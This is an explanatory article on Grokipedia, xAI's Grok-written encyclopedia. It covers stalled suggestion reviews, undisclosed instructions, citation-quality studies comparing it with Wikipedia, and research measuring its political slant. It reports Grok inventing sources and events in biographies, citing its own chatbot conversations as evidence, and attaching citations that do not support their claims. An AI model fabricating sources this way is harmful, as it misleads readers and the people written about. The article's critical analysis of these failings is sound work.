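Reviews may have been falling behind before they stopped. In August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision. Since April, users had been submitting about 216 a week, or about 3,000 in total. If both figures cover the same pages, most of the waiting suggestions were submitted before reviews stopped.

The halt wasted a good deal of unpaid work. Thirteen people had made nearly 40,000 suggestions, or 42.6 per cent of all those from humans, and one of them had submitted more than 8,000. Like Wikipedia, Grokipedia had acquired a small group of dedicated volunteers, but they could not update the articles themselves. People could not get false claims removed from their biographies, and other chatbots kept citing the site.

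It is unclear how many people read the outdated articles. Similarweb estimated that Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits in June, but Grokipedia's own counter had recorded more than 83 million views of the Barack Obama article alone since the launch. These figures are hard to reconcile unless automated programs account for many of the views.

In late September 2026, Grok resumed work. Many articles received a note about rechecking all their references. Mynet found that Grok had checked Obama's article two days earlier and had also checked Musk's, but had last checked Honolulu's about seven months before. A request for a new article on Meta's Muse chatbot went into review.

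Version 0.3 followed on 30 September. ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) describes a new logo, a homepage with featured and most-read articles, and a redesigned page of live edits. The edits page matters most to readers who want to follow Grok's decisions, because an earlier public feed had stopped working between mid-January and early March. The articles looked largely unchanged. xAI did not immediately respond when asked about the update, and it has not explained why the reviews stopped or resumed. Adair still found out-of-date articles in November.

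### What xAI has not disclosed

xAI has not said which version of Grok writes the articles, or whether the same version reviews the suggestions. It has not published the instructions for either task, although it did publish the chatbot's prompts in 2025. Nor has it said whether employees can overrule Grok, or whether some subjects, such as Musk himself, have special rules. Musk has said that such processes should be open source, but CJR found that many of them remain largely invisible.

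A few of the rules are partly visible. Tech Policy Press' *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* cites criteria by which Grokipedia gives some sources low priority, including "emotional bias", labels such as "pseudoscience" and a failure to present alternative perspectives. A medical article that accurately calls a quack cure pseudoscience could therefore count as a worse source than one that treats the cure as an open question. It is unclear how much weight each criterion carries or how Grok treats a source that is blunt but accurate.

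Jason Koebler's *Grokipedia Is the Antithesis of Everything That Makes Wikipedia Good*, published by 404 Media, reports that some articles contained stray text such as "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki". This looks like a trace of an instruction not to cite Wikipedia. If so, xAI forbade Grok to cite Wikipedia even though many Grokipedia articles were copied from it. But the phrase may instead come from the model's own reasoning, and nobody outside xAI can tell which without seeing the prompt.

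Reporters could rerun old prompts on the chatbot and see how its answers changed, but researchers studying Grokipedia have only the finished articles and any saved copies. *What did Elon change?* (2025) came with a downloadable copy of the site's full text, so anyone can compare an early article with its present version. The comparison can show which sentences changed, but not whether xAI switched to a new model, gave Grok new instructions, or reran the old instructions.

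## Which sources Grokipedia cites

Anyone can count the sources in Grokipedia's reference lists, even without xAI's instructions to Grok. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8 per cent of the total, between 28 and 30 October 2025, within three days of the launch. They matched these by title with Wikipedia's articles of 28 October. *What did Elon change?*, their paper, compares the text and citations. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, an arm of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, but did this study independently.

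All their figures describe version 0.1 and may no longer hold, given the site's growth and the apparent rewrite of March 2026.

### How much of the text came from Wikipedia

To compare the wording, Triedman and Mantzarlis cut every article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens (words or pieces of words). They used a small language model to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared passages from the two versions of an article by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

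The 496,058 articles with a notice crediting Wikipedia, 56 per cent of the total, had an average similarity of 0.90 to their Wikipedia counterparts, compared with 0.77 for the 385,139 without the notice. These scores measure similarity of meaning, not shared wording. The 0.77 is harder to interpret because independently written passages on the same subject would also be similar, and the paper gives no score for such pairs.

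Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in West Bengal had no notice, but it repeated Wikipedia's sentences word for word. It also repeated the mistake "Commissioned on 1996", which is clearer evidence of copying. The 56 per cent is therefore a minimum for the share of articles that contain Wikipedia's text.

Grok rewrote some kinds of article more often than others. In a sample of 30,000, it had mostly kept Wikipedia's short and unfinished entries, while the articles Wikipedia rates most highly were much more likely to lack the notice. The notice usually appeared on articles about biology, computing and sport, but usually not on those about politics, history, religion and people's lives. Of 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93.1 per cent lacked it, compared with about 44 per cent of all articles. (The paper compares the 93.1 per cent with 56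 per cent, the share of all articles that has the notice.) Triedman and Mantzarlis suspect that xAI gave Grok different instructions for the two groups.

Despite this dependence, Grokipedia rarely cites Wikipedia. Sites belonging to the Wikimedia Foundation appear 445 times in its references, or about once in every 100,000 citations. The low number isn't a fault in itself, since Wikipedia doesn't accept itself as a source either. But Grokipedia sometimes copied a statement from Wikipedia and dropped the citation that supported it. In *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, a review for PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) found that Grokipedia's article about Monday was a 96 per cent match for Wikipedia's, according to a plagiarism checker. Wikipedia's version had 22 references and Grokipedia's had none, only the notice, so readers had to go to Wikipedia to find the source for the etymology.

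### A small share of citations and a larger share of articles

Grokipedia 0.1 had almost twice as many citations as the matching Wikipedia articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis first used Wikipedia's perennial sources list to judge the quality of the citations.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
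| Citations to "blacklisted" sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source, counting only those without the notice on Grokipedia | 0.9% | 11.7% |

About one Grokipedia citation in a thousand went to a blacklisted site, but one article in 18 contained such a citation. The share of articles is higher because a typical article has dozens of citations. The paper's totals imply somewhat over 40 million citations, or nearly 50 per article. The paper also reports that the blacklisted share rose by 275 per cent, which puts the unrounded figure near 0.15 per cent. At that rate, a thousand articles with 50 citations each would contain about 75 blacklisted citations, and 7.5 per cent of the articles would be affected if each citation were in a different article. The real figure is lower, presumably because some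 articles contain several.

Blacklisted sites are cited in 5.5 per cent of Grokipedia articles and 0.6 per cent of Wikipedia articles, a ninefold difference that arises partly because Grokipedia has about twice as many citations. That alone would have roughly doubled the number of affected articles. The rest of the difference comes from Grok's choice of sources, since each Grokipedia citation was nearly four times as likely as a Wikipedia citation to link to a blacklisted site.

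About 45,000 of the roughly 49,000 articles that cited a blacklisted source did not carry the Wikipedia notice, so Grok rarely added such a source where it kept Wikipedia's text. On controversial subjects, 21.7 per cent of Grokipedia's articles cited a blacklisted source and 85.5 per cent cited a generally unreliable one.

Much smaller figures drew the most attention. Grokipedia's more than 40 million citations included 42 to Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, and 34 to the conspiracy site InfoWars, while Wikipedia cited neither. An encyclopedia might have good reason to cite Stormfront as evidence of what neo-Nazis write, but Grokipedia also used InfoWars as a source on the facts. Its article "Clinton body count", about the conspiracy theory that Bill and Hillary Clinton have had associates killed, cited InfoWars twice. Grok summarised the site's lists of deaths as a case for "scrutiny beyond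 mainstream dismissals" and did not warn readers about the site's record.

Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* counts 2.6 million citations, about 6 per cent of the total, to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted. The share of citations to generally reliable sources fell from 12.7 to 7.7 per cent, but because the total almost doubled, their number rose by up to a fifth. The number of citations to generally unreliable sources more than tripled.

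### Whether Wikipedia's list is a fair measure

Musk's supporters can object that these ratings come from the editors he accuses of bias. The two sides disagree about major publications as well as obscure ones. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* reports that Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger has argued that editors should treat *The Epoch Times*, a right-wing newspaper, as reliable.

The comparison would favour Wikipedia even if every rating were fair, because Wikipedia's editors choose sources with the list in mind. Its rate of blacklisted citations is low partly because its software blocks such links. The higher rate on Grokipedia shows that Grok was following different rules, as xAI intended.

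Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the test with scores that did not come from Wikipedia's editors. They used scores from Lin and colleagues, who had combined several sets of expert ratings of news sites into a single scale from 0 to 1. Sites scoring 0.6 or more received 27.4 per cent of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3 per cent of Grokipedia's. Sites scoring 0.2 or less received three times as large a share on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, but that was only 12,522 citations, or 0.03 per cent.

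The external scores support the finding that Grokipedia's sources were worse on average, but they show a smaller gap. The share of citations going to good sources is 22 per cent lower on Grokipedia by these scores and 39 per cent lower by Wikipedia's list. Some of this difference could arise because the two measures cover different websites, but it would also be expected if Wikipedia's list exaggerated the problem. Neither measure rates most of the citations in either encyclopedia.

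Readers who think that expert raters share the Wikipedia editors' politics won't accept the external scores either, so the names of the sites are more informative for them. Triedman and Mantzarlis looked at 1,071 scored sites that Grokipedia cited and Wikipedia cited at most once. These included *Breitbart*, with 566 citations, the Indian right-wing magazine *Swarajya*, with 6,369, and two state media outlets, China's *Global Times*, with 2,903, and Iran's Press TV, with 778. Ancient Origins, which critics accuse of promoting pseudoscience, had 7,665.

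This collection looks more like the result of weak filtering than of a plan to replace left-leaning sources with right-leaning ones. The sites' average score was 0.48, about the middle of the scale, so Grok was adding many mediocre sites as well as extreme ones.

### Which kinds of source replace which

Grokipedia still cited the established press in version 0.1. Of the 100 sites it cited most often, 57 were also in Wikipedia's top 100, including *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and the BBC. But Grokipedia's top 100 had fewer mainstream news outlets than Wikipedia's (29 compared with 40), more academic sites (19 compared with two) and more government sites. By this count, Grokipedia seems to have replaced some news sources with academic ones, which many readers would consider an improvement.

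A later study of individual citations, *Epistemic Substitution*, suggests the opposite. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) collected both encyclopedias' versions of 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles in September 2026. They sorted nearly 600,000 citations by the kind of source cited, regardless of which site it was on. A *New York Times* opinion column counted as opinion, and a university press book counted as academic even if the link went to Google Books.

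| Kind of source | Wikipedia | Grokipedia, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| News and journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic and scholarly | 26.7% | 9.9% |
| Government and official | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| Corporate and commercial | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Encyclopedias and other reference works | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| Charities, campaign groups and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Opinion and advocacy | 2.0% | 2.7% |
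| Posts and other content by private individuals | 1.4% | 6.6% |

Grokipedia's share of academic sources is little more than a third of Wikipedia's. The two studies differ mostly in what they count. Nineteen academic sites can make the top 100 without receiving many citations each. A ranking of sites also leaves out most of Wikipedia's scholarly books, because it does not class Google Books or the Internet Archive as academic, and other book citations have no link. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations in the 2026 study link to books on those two sites.

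A change in Grokipedia over time is unlikely to explain the contrast, although the studies also looked at different articles almost a year apart. In Mehdizadeh and colleagues' copies of 69 Grokipedia articles from November 2025, academic sources already made up only 9.9 per cent of citations. By September 2026 the figure was 10.4 per cent. Over the same period, the share of citations to news fell by 3.6 percentage points and the share to reference works rose by 2.5.

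Academic sources made up a smaller share of an average article's citations on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia in all four of the broad subject areas the researchers compared. In history and society, the share was 14 per cent on Grokipedia and 36 per cent on Wikipedia. In science and technology, it was 25 and 35 per cent. The researchers repeated the analysis on 200 articles from Wikipedia's list of its most important subjects, and the two sites differed in the same direction for every kind of source. Academic work made up a much larger share on both sites in this sample, at 35.8 per cent on Grokipedia and 61.8 per cent on Wikipedia.

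A single language model sorted the citations, so the categories are somewhat uncertain. A second model agreed with it on 81.8 per cent of a sample of 400. Two people checked 200 of those and agreed with each other on 90 per cent of the citations where the models had agreed, but on only 30 per cent where the models had not. News and opinion are therefore hard to tell apart, and the small difference in opinion sources may mean little. The gap in academic sources is too wide for sorting errors to explain easily.

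A less scholarly reference list can be just as accurate. A census table, for example, is a better source for a town's population than a journal article that quotes it. But the change affects who has checked a claim before Grok repeats it. Reviewers check journal papers and editors check newspaper articles, while a company's account of its own products may have had no independent check.

A contributor to the British magazine Prospect found that 23 of the 98 citations in the Grokipedia article about him led to his own website, compared with three of 29 in his Wikipedia article. He attributes this to Grokipedia favouring self-published material over sources it treats as biased, such as mainstream news organisations.

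Distrust of the press would explain the smaller share of news, but not why the share of scholarly sources fell even more steeply. Grok may rely on web search results, which favour company pages and other encyclopedias over printed books. Mehdizadeh and colleagues say they can't tell whether the cause is Grok's instructions, its search method or the model itself.

The researchers did find another sign of an automatic process. Grokipedia adds about 21 citations for every additional 1,000 words, with little variation between articles, as if to meet a quota. Wikipedia averages 34 per 1,000 words in these articles and varies about three times as much. This reverses the finding from version 0.1 that Grokipedia had more citations, probably because the later study chose articles that Wikipedia's volunteers had worked on most and counted every source within a footnote separately.

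### Grok as its own source

Grokipedia sometimes cites Grok. In version 0.1, Triedman and Mantzarlis found 232 citations to the @grok account on X and 1,050 to conversations with the chatbot that users had made public. Musk's account was cited 186 times, compared with 49 in the matching Wikipedia articles.

For example, the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites a conversation between an X user and Grok. The user asked, "Can you dig up some dirt on Guy Verhofstadt please?" and Grok gave a long answer, which it described as partly solid and partly speculative. The user then shared the conversation, which gave it a web address. Grok later cited it in the encyclopedia article to support the claim that a food contamination scandal had damaged trust in Belgian institutions during Verhofstadt's time in office. The claim may well be true, but the citation adds no evidence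 for it, because the link leads only to an earlier statement by the same family of models. The article also omits Grok's caveat that its answer was partly speculative.

Grokipedia had apparently not adopted Wikipedia's rule against citing itself by September 2026. That month, Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted 269 citations to Grokipedia's own pages in 29 of their 1,000 articles, including those on Iran and Israel. None of their 69 articles from November 2025 contained any. The samples differ too much to establish a trend, but the later one shows that self-citation is not confined to version 0.1.

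### Citations that don't support the claim

Even a respectable source may not support the sentence that cites it. Neither of the large studies checked for this, so the evidence comes from people who looked up individual references.

Tuquero compared Grokipedia's additions with Wikipedia's text in November 2025, when the site was still at version 0.1. In the article on the Canadian singer Feist, Grok had added that her father died in May 2021. The citation led to a *Vice* list of the best Canadian indie rock songs, published in 2017, when her father was still alive. The article on the "culminating point", a concept from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, cited the wrong chapter of his book. For Adele's song "Hello", several references were Instagram videos that repeated unattributed commentary.

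A count of sources by site would have included the Feist citation as an ordinary magazine reference. It is unclear how common such errors are, because Tuquero picked a few articles and did not calculate a rate. PolitiFact also wrongly reported that Grokipedia had misstated the order in which the Nobel Prizes are presented, and withdrew the claim on 5 December.

Grokipedia sometimes cites sources that do not exist. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, Savage (2026) found that the basic facts in his entry were accurate and seemed to come from Wikipedia and his official biographies, but that Grok had invented articles and events to support the entry's criticism of his work. Grok removed most of these after a volunteer asked it to review Savage's complaint.

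Bad sources can cause errors even when Grok reports them faithfully. Sanger, who is much more sympathetic to Musk's complaint about Wikipedia, attributed several inaccuracies in version 0.1 to bad sources. He thought Grokipedia was unable to judge when a source might be wrong, especially when it conflicted with others. He suggested that Grokipedia list uncertain points and ask people who know the subject about them.

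The most recent of these assessments is in some respects the most favourable to Grokipedia. In November 2026 Adair found 32 errors in the 5,600-word article about his own career, the one that did not confuse him with the baseball coach. Only seven were details Grok seemed to have made up, such as an award from Manhattan College. The article explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. Adair would have given a student a D for it. Wikipedia's 700-word article on him had no errors.

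Adair did not think Wikipedia's article about him was good either. It dwelt on trivial events, neglected more important ones and included no criticism of his work. He credits Grokipedia with finding obscure details, adding context that Wikipedia often lacks and balancing articles that need it. But its article about him, whose research impressed him, contained an average of one error every 175 words. He recognised them at once because he was the subject, which most readers of a biography can't do. If Wikipedia's overworked editors used AI to find details and context, as he suggests, they would still have to check the results.

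## Measuring Grokipedia's political slant

An encyclopedia can cite respectable sources and still take sides, because its writer chooses which facts to include and how to word them. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis counted Grokipedia's citations but left subtle changes of framing for later work. Other researchers have since tried to measure the slant, and have variously described Grokipedia as right-leaning, polarising, and broadly similar to Wikipedia.

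The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), the largest comparison, looks at the politics of the news outlets that articles cite. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) and *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) both use software to rate individual sentences, the first in articles on divisive issues and the second in biographies of American politicians. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) counts sentences of praise and conflict in the opening sections of articles. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, by three researchers at Ghent University, uses AI models to grade whole articles for neutrality.

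| Study | Pairs of articles | Grokipedia text from | Measure of slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and Yasseri | 17,790 from Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles | November 2025 | Politics of the news outlets cited |
| Eibl and colleagues | 6 on divisive American issues | November to December 2025 | Left–right score for each sentence |
| Hadad and colleagues | 395 on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories | October to November 2025 | Praise and conflict in the opening section |
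| *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* | 1,394 on members of governments worldwide | Version 0.2 | Neutrality ratings from four AI models |
| Koch and Posztos | 1,614 on US politicians | February and November 2026 | Which side each sentence's author seems to support |

### To the right of Wikipedia, but not far

Mohammadi and Yasseri took their scores for news outlets from public datasets, in which an outlet's political leaning is inferred from the people who share it on social media. An article's score is the average for the outlets it cites, and its shift is the Grokipedia score minus the Wikipedia score. In an invented example, a Wikipedia article that cites two outlets, at −0.4 and −0.2, scores −0.3. If Grokipedia replaces the first outlet with one at +0.2, its article scores 0 and the shift is +0.3, a move to the right.

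The researchers also combined eight measures of how similar the two texts in each pair were. The pairs fell into two groups, with 34 per cent closely alike and 66 per cent clearly different. The political slant of the sources hardly shifted in the similar pairs. In the other group it shifted to the right on average, although many articles moved left, and the outlets Grokipedia cited most often were still mainly left-leaning.

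Religion, history, and literature and art had the strongest rightward shifts in sources among 14 subject areas. Politics was not among the areas with the largest shifts in sources, though it was among those where the wording differed most. This is surprising if Musk's complaint about political coverage was behind the change. The ranking is also somewhat unstable. An earlier version of the preprint, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, listed religion, history, languages and business, so only religion and history appear in both lists. Trinity College Dublin's press release, *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), calls the shift in the sensitive subjects "consistent", but an average cannot show consistency.

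This method covers only widely shared news outlets. It leaves out books, government sites and think tanks, although *Epistemic Substitution* found that news made up less than a third of Grokipedia's citations in its sample. It also gives a conservative newspaper the same score whether an article cites it for a football result or for an editorial on abortion.

Eibl and colleagues avoided that problem by scoring the text itself. They ran every sentence of the articles on abortion, cannabis legalisation, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration through a classifier, which its developer had trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles to score text from 0 for left-wing to 1 for right-wing. Grokipedia's average was further to the right than Wikipedia's on all six subjects, and the difference was statistically significant on four. The articles in both encyclopedias still averaged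 on the left half of the scale, except Grokipedia's articles on cannabis and gun control, which averaged about 0.6.

The researchers also looked at what readers see first, since people read only about 18 per cent of the words on a typical web page. They scored how close to the top each encyclopedia placed left-leaning and right-leaning sentences within that opening portion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the encyclopedias' scores differed by an average of 0.07 for left-leaning sentences and 0.28 for right-leaning ones, which Grokipedia tended to place higher.

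Each of the six articles contains hundreds of sentences, so their averages are fairly precise, but the sample is too small to show whether an article on taxation or policing would follow the same pattern. Eibl and colleagues conclude that Grokipedia has a "modest but consistent right-leaning bias" relative to Wikipedia, which is a fair description for these six subjects.

### How the two encyclopedias treat politicians

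Biographies are a harder test of neutrality than articles about issues, because a writer can favour a politician without taking a position on policy. Hadad and colleagues had a small language model label whether each sentence in an article's opening section praised someone and whether it focused on a dispute. They then checked whether the articles with the most praise on Wikipedia also had the most on Grokipedia. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship, the result for praise was 0.65 for geopolitics, 0.54 for conspiracy theories and 0.47 for US politics. The results for disputes were similar.

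A correlation of this kind compares only the order of the articles, so it would have been perfect if Grokipedia had added the same amount of praise to every page. The exceptions are more informative. Grokipedia's pages on Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth, Steve Bannon and Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, all contained more praise and put less emphasis on conflict than Wikipedia's. Its pages on the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones and the activist Laura Loomer also contained more praise. These subjects are all on the American right, but they are examples that stood out on a chart, and the paper gives no averages by party.

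The same team mapped who supports or opposes whom across the full text of the articles. The balance was nearly the same in both encyclopedias for more than three-quarters of the people and organisations studied, so Grok had mostly kept the story and changed the tone in certain places. In *To wiki, perchance to groki*, a review for Wikipedia's community newspaper, Bayer and Mitchsavl (2026) point out that the team's paper treats every page with a notice crediting Wikipedia as an unaltered copy, although Triedman and Mantzarlis had found that such pages were close to the originals but not identical. This affects the paper's findings about which pages Grok rewrote, but not its counts of praise and conflict.

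*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* is a broader test that uses whole articles about people who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Four models (Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5) rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. On average, they rated 39 per cent of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7 per cent of Wikipedia's as biased in either direction.

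| AI judge | Grokipedia articles rated biased | Wikipedia articles rated biased |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 84.8% | 65.3% |
| Grok | 34.4% | 30.0% |
| Mistral | 20.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek | 15.9% | 10.3% |
| Average | 39.0% | 29.7% |

The averages combine very different judgments of what counts as bias. Claude found bias in most of Wikipedia's articles, while DeepSeek found it in about a tenth. Without Claude, the averages would be 23.7 per cent for Grokipedia and 17.9 per cent for Wikipedia, and the gap would shrink from about nine percentage points to six. The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size, because all four judges rated Grokipedia as less neutral.

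Grok's verdict drew particular interest because Grok wrote the articles. If a model tends to favor its own style, Grok should have been lenient with Grokipedia, and its gap was indeed the smallest. The researchers take its verdict as evidence that the slant is in the articles rather than in the judges' biases. That goes too far, because all four models learned from much the same public text, including Wikipedia, and could share a preference for Wikipedia's style. The study had no human raters to test this.

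To find out whom the bias favoured, the researchers used experts' scores for each politician's party on nine dimensions, including economic policy, immigration and LGBT equality. They estimated how much each dimension affected the politician's favourability rating, holding the others constant. On Grokipedia, a politician whose party was one standard deviation further to the economic right (a typical distance between parties in the sample) was rated 0.22 points more favourably. On Wikipedia, economic policy made no significant difference. Politicians whose parties were more supportive of LGBT equality were rated slightly less favourably on Grokipedia, by 0.10 points, and slightly more favourably on Wikipedia, by 0.08.

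These effects are small on a five-point scale, and a party's position is only a rough guide to what an individual minister believes. But together the nine dimensions explained 22 per cent of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings, compared with 6 per cent in Wikipedia's. Grokipedia also favoured politicians from parties committed to free elections and democratic norms, so the pattern isn't simply right-wing.

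### A worked example: how far a biography moves

Koch and Posztos examined the link between ideology and portrayal most closely. They measured ideology with DW-NOMINATE, which doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a text. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed this method, which places members of Congress on a line according to how they voted. It treats each vote as a choice between two positions on the line and finds the place for each member that best fits all their votes, so members who usually vote together end up close to each other. Scores run from about −1 for the most liberal to about +1 for the most conservative.

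The researchers scored the biographies with a classifier called Political DEBATE, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true given a piece of text. For each sentence, they used it to estimate the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's "lean" is the average of the first probability minus the average of the second. Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, had a lean of 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia, a shift to the right of 0.126.

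That is the average for Republicans. In February 2026, 89 per cent of the 572 Republican biographies had shifted to the right. The 590 Democratic biographies had an average shift of 0.001, and 53 per cent of them had moved right, about what one would expect by chance. The average across all 98,013 matched biographies, most of them of people who were not American politicians, was 0.002, so the shift is not a general feature of Grok's prose.

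It would be natural to conclude that Grokipedia favours Republicans and leaves Democrats alone. The voting scores, which were available for 1,022 of the politicians, suggest something else. As politicians become more conservative, the lean of their biographies rises on both encyclopedias, by 0.210 per unit of voting score on Wikipedia and by 0.437 on Grokipedia. The difference between these slopes is 0.227, and the average shift follows a straight line:

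shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

For a fairly conservative Republican with a score of +0.5, the formula gives a shift of 0.067 + 0.114 = +0.181. For a fairly liberal Democrat with a score of −0.4, it gives 0.067 − 0.091 = −0.024, a small move to the left. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.30. These are averages for politicians with a given score, and individual biographies vary.

| Voting score | Stretch (0.227 × score) | Offset | Total shift |
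|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.136 | +0.067 | −0.069 |
| −0.4 | −0.091 | +0.067 | −0.024 |
| −0.3 | −0.068 | +0.067 | −0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.067 | +0.067 |
| +0.3 | +0.068 | +0.067 | +0.135 |
| +0.5 | +0.114 | +0.067 | +0.181 |

The second column is the stretch, which on its own would shift liberals' biographies to the left and conservatives' to the right by equal amounts, leaving them further apart than on Wikipedia. The third column is a constant shift to the right for everyone. For a Republican at +0.3, the two add up to twice the shift that the stretch alone would produce, while for a Democrat at −0.3 they cancel out.

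This is why the average Democrat hardly moves. If the line fits Democrats well, an average shift of zero implies that their average score is about −0.3, where the two effects cancel. Democrats more moderate than that shift right and more liberal ones shift left, so their movements offset each other in the party average. A researcher who compared only the party averages would see a bias towards Republicans and miss the leftward shift among the most liberal Democrats.

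The stretch is a more robust result than the offset. The ratio between the slopes stayed close to two when the researchers looked only at members of the current Congress, at each party separately, or at the third of biographies whose lengths were most similar. It also held across the apparent rewrite of March 2026, since the averages for the same politicians in November were almost the same, at 0.125 for Republicans and 0.000 for Democrats. The size of the offset depends on where political scientists put the zero on the voting scale, which isn't a natural point of neutrality. If they had put it at −0.3, the formula would have no offset, although every biography would have shifted by the same amount.

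### "Right-leaning" or "polarising"

Koch and Posztos write that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum "rather than favoring a party", but their figures also show an average shift of about 0.06 to the right across the 1,162 politicians in the February sample. The formula gives a shift of only 0.069 to the left for a very liberal politician at −0.6, compared with 0.203 to the right for an equally conservative one at +0.6.

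An encyclopedia can be right-leaning on average and also polarising, meaning that its sentences are spread more widely between left and right. Eibl and colleagues found signs of both in their six articles. Grokipedia's average was further right than Wikipedia's, and on abortion, gun control, immigration and climate change its sentences tended to cluster more at the two ends of the scale.

The AI judges' ratings are harder to reconcile with the stretch. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would. If so, the judges should have found flattering articles about both the left and the right. They rated Grokipedia as generally favourable to politicians, but less so when a politician's party was socially liberal and much more so when it was economically right-wing. Part of the difference could come from the samples, because one study covers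 Americans and the other ministers from many countries.

The AI judges assessed whether an article treated its subject favourably, while the classifier estimated its author's politics. A hostile biography of a socialist senator might list her most radical proposals at length. The judges would presumably mark it as biased against her, but the classifier might classify its author as liberal because of those proposals. The same article could therefore show a leftward shift on one measure and unfavourable treatment on the other.

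### Describing a position and endorsing it

The most important open question about the stretched spectrum is whether the classifier makes this mistake. Koch and Posztos introduce their method with an example that shows the difficulty. In 2019 DeWine signed a law banning abortion once doctors can detect a heartbeat in the embryo. Wikipedia states that he signed it. Grokipedia's sentence includes this fact but begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate" and adds that the limit typically falls at around six weeks of pregnancy. The classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's.

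That phrase would not move a careful reader from near-certainty in one direction to near-certainty in the other. "Pro-life" is the movement's preferred term, and a writer who chooses it over "anti-abortion" may be showing sympathy. But DeWine has long opposed abortion, so the sentence can also be read as an accurate description of him. The six-week figure is, if anything, a detail that opponents of such laws like to mention.

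The classifier behind the six-article study has a similar weakness. One sentence it labelled left-leaning, from Grokipedia, gives the number of children and adults killed in the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting and adds that the attack renewed calls for federal action. One it labelled right-leaning reports that the Czech Republic amended its charter of rights in 2021 to protect armed self-defence. Both are statements of fact. Newspapers on one side may report such facts more often, which would explain why a program trained on newspapers associates them with that side. If so, the score partly reflects which facts an encyclopedia includes. That selection can be biased, but a high score alone doesn't prove that it is.

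Koch and Posztos acknowledge the problem and point to evidence of it in Wikipedia's own slope. Wikipedia's biographies of conservatives read as more conservative, and unless Wikipedia also takes each politician's side, this is simply because they describe conservative positions. Some of Grokipedia's steeper slope could have the same cause, if Grok devotes more of each biography to the politician's beliefs and less to committee assignments and election results. The comparison of articles of similar length doesn't rule this out, because two biographies of equal length can divide their space differently.

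A check without a language model has the same limitation. The researchers counted phrases that Republicans use more than Democrats in congressional speeches and found that they had become more frequent in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans but not of Democrats. A sympathetic biography of a Republican would contain more such phrases, but so would a neutral one that described his positions in detail and in his own terms.

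One result fits endorsement somewhat better. In Republican biographies, the average probability that the author supports conservatives rose by 0.129, while the probability for liberals rose by only 0.002. In Democratic biographies, both rose by about 0.04. If Grok were merely adding political detail about everyone, including their opponents' arguments, both probabilities would probably have risen for Republicans too. Instead, the Republican biographies seem to have gained material mostly from one side. To check this, the researchers would still need people to read a sample of the sentences and mark whether each takes a side or only reports one, which they have not done.

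### Wikipedia as the baseline

A shift measures how far apart two texts are, but it doesn't show which one is less neutral. Musk argues that Wikipedia leans left. If he is right, an encyclopedia that corrected this bias would also show a rightward shift. His premise has some independent support. The German broadcaster DW cites work by Harvard University and the conservative-leaning Manhattan Institute that found some evidence of left-wing bias on Wikipedia.

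A uniform left-wing bias on Wikipedia could explain the formula's offset, because correcting it would move every biography to the right by the same amount, but it could not explain the stretch. For the whole result to be a correction, Wikipedia would have to make the most conservative politicians sound too liberal and the most liberal ones sound too conservative. That is possible, because Wikipedia's rules favour flat, cautious prose, which may understate how far apart politicians are. But this is a different complaint from the one Musk has made.

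Studies that score each encyclopedia separately have the same problem, because they also need a standard of neutrality. The six-article study used a program that learned to tell left-wing newspapers from right-wing ones, and the middle of its scale is the midpoint between the two groups. Text scored "left of centre" is closer in wording to the left-wing newspapers, and a sentence about a scientific finding can score that way. Koch and Posztos decline to interpret absolute scores for this kind of prose and only compare the two encyclopedias with each other. The scores for news outlets use another standard, the politics of the people who share their articles.

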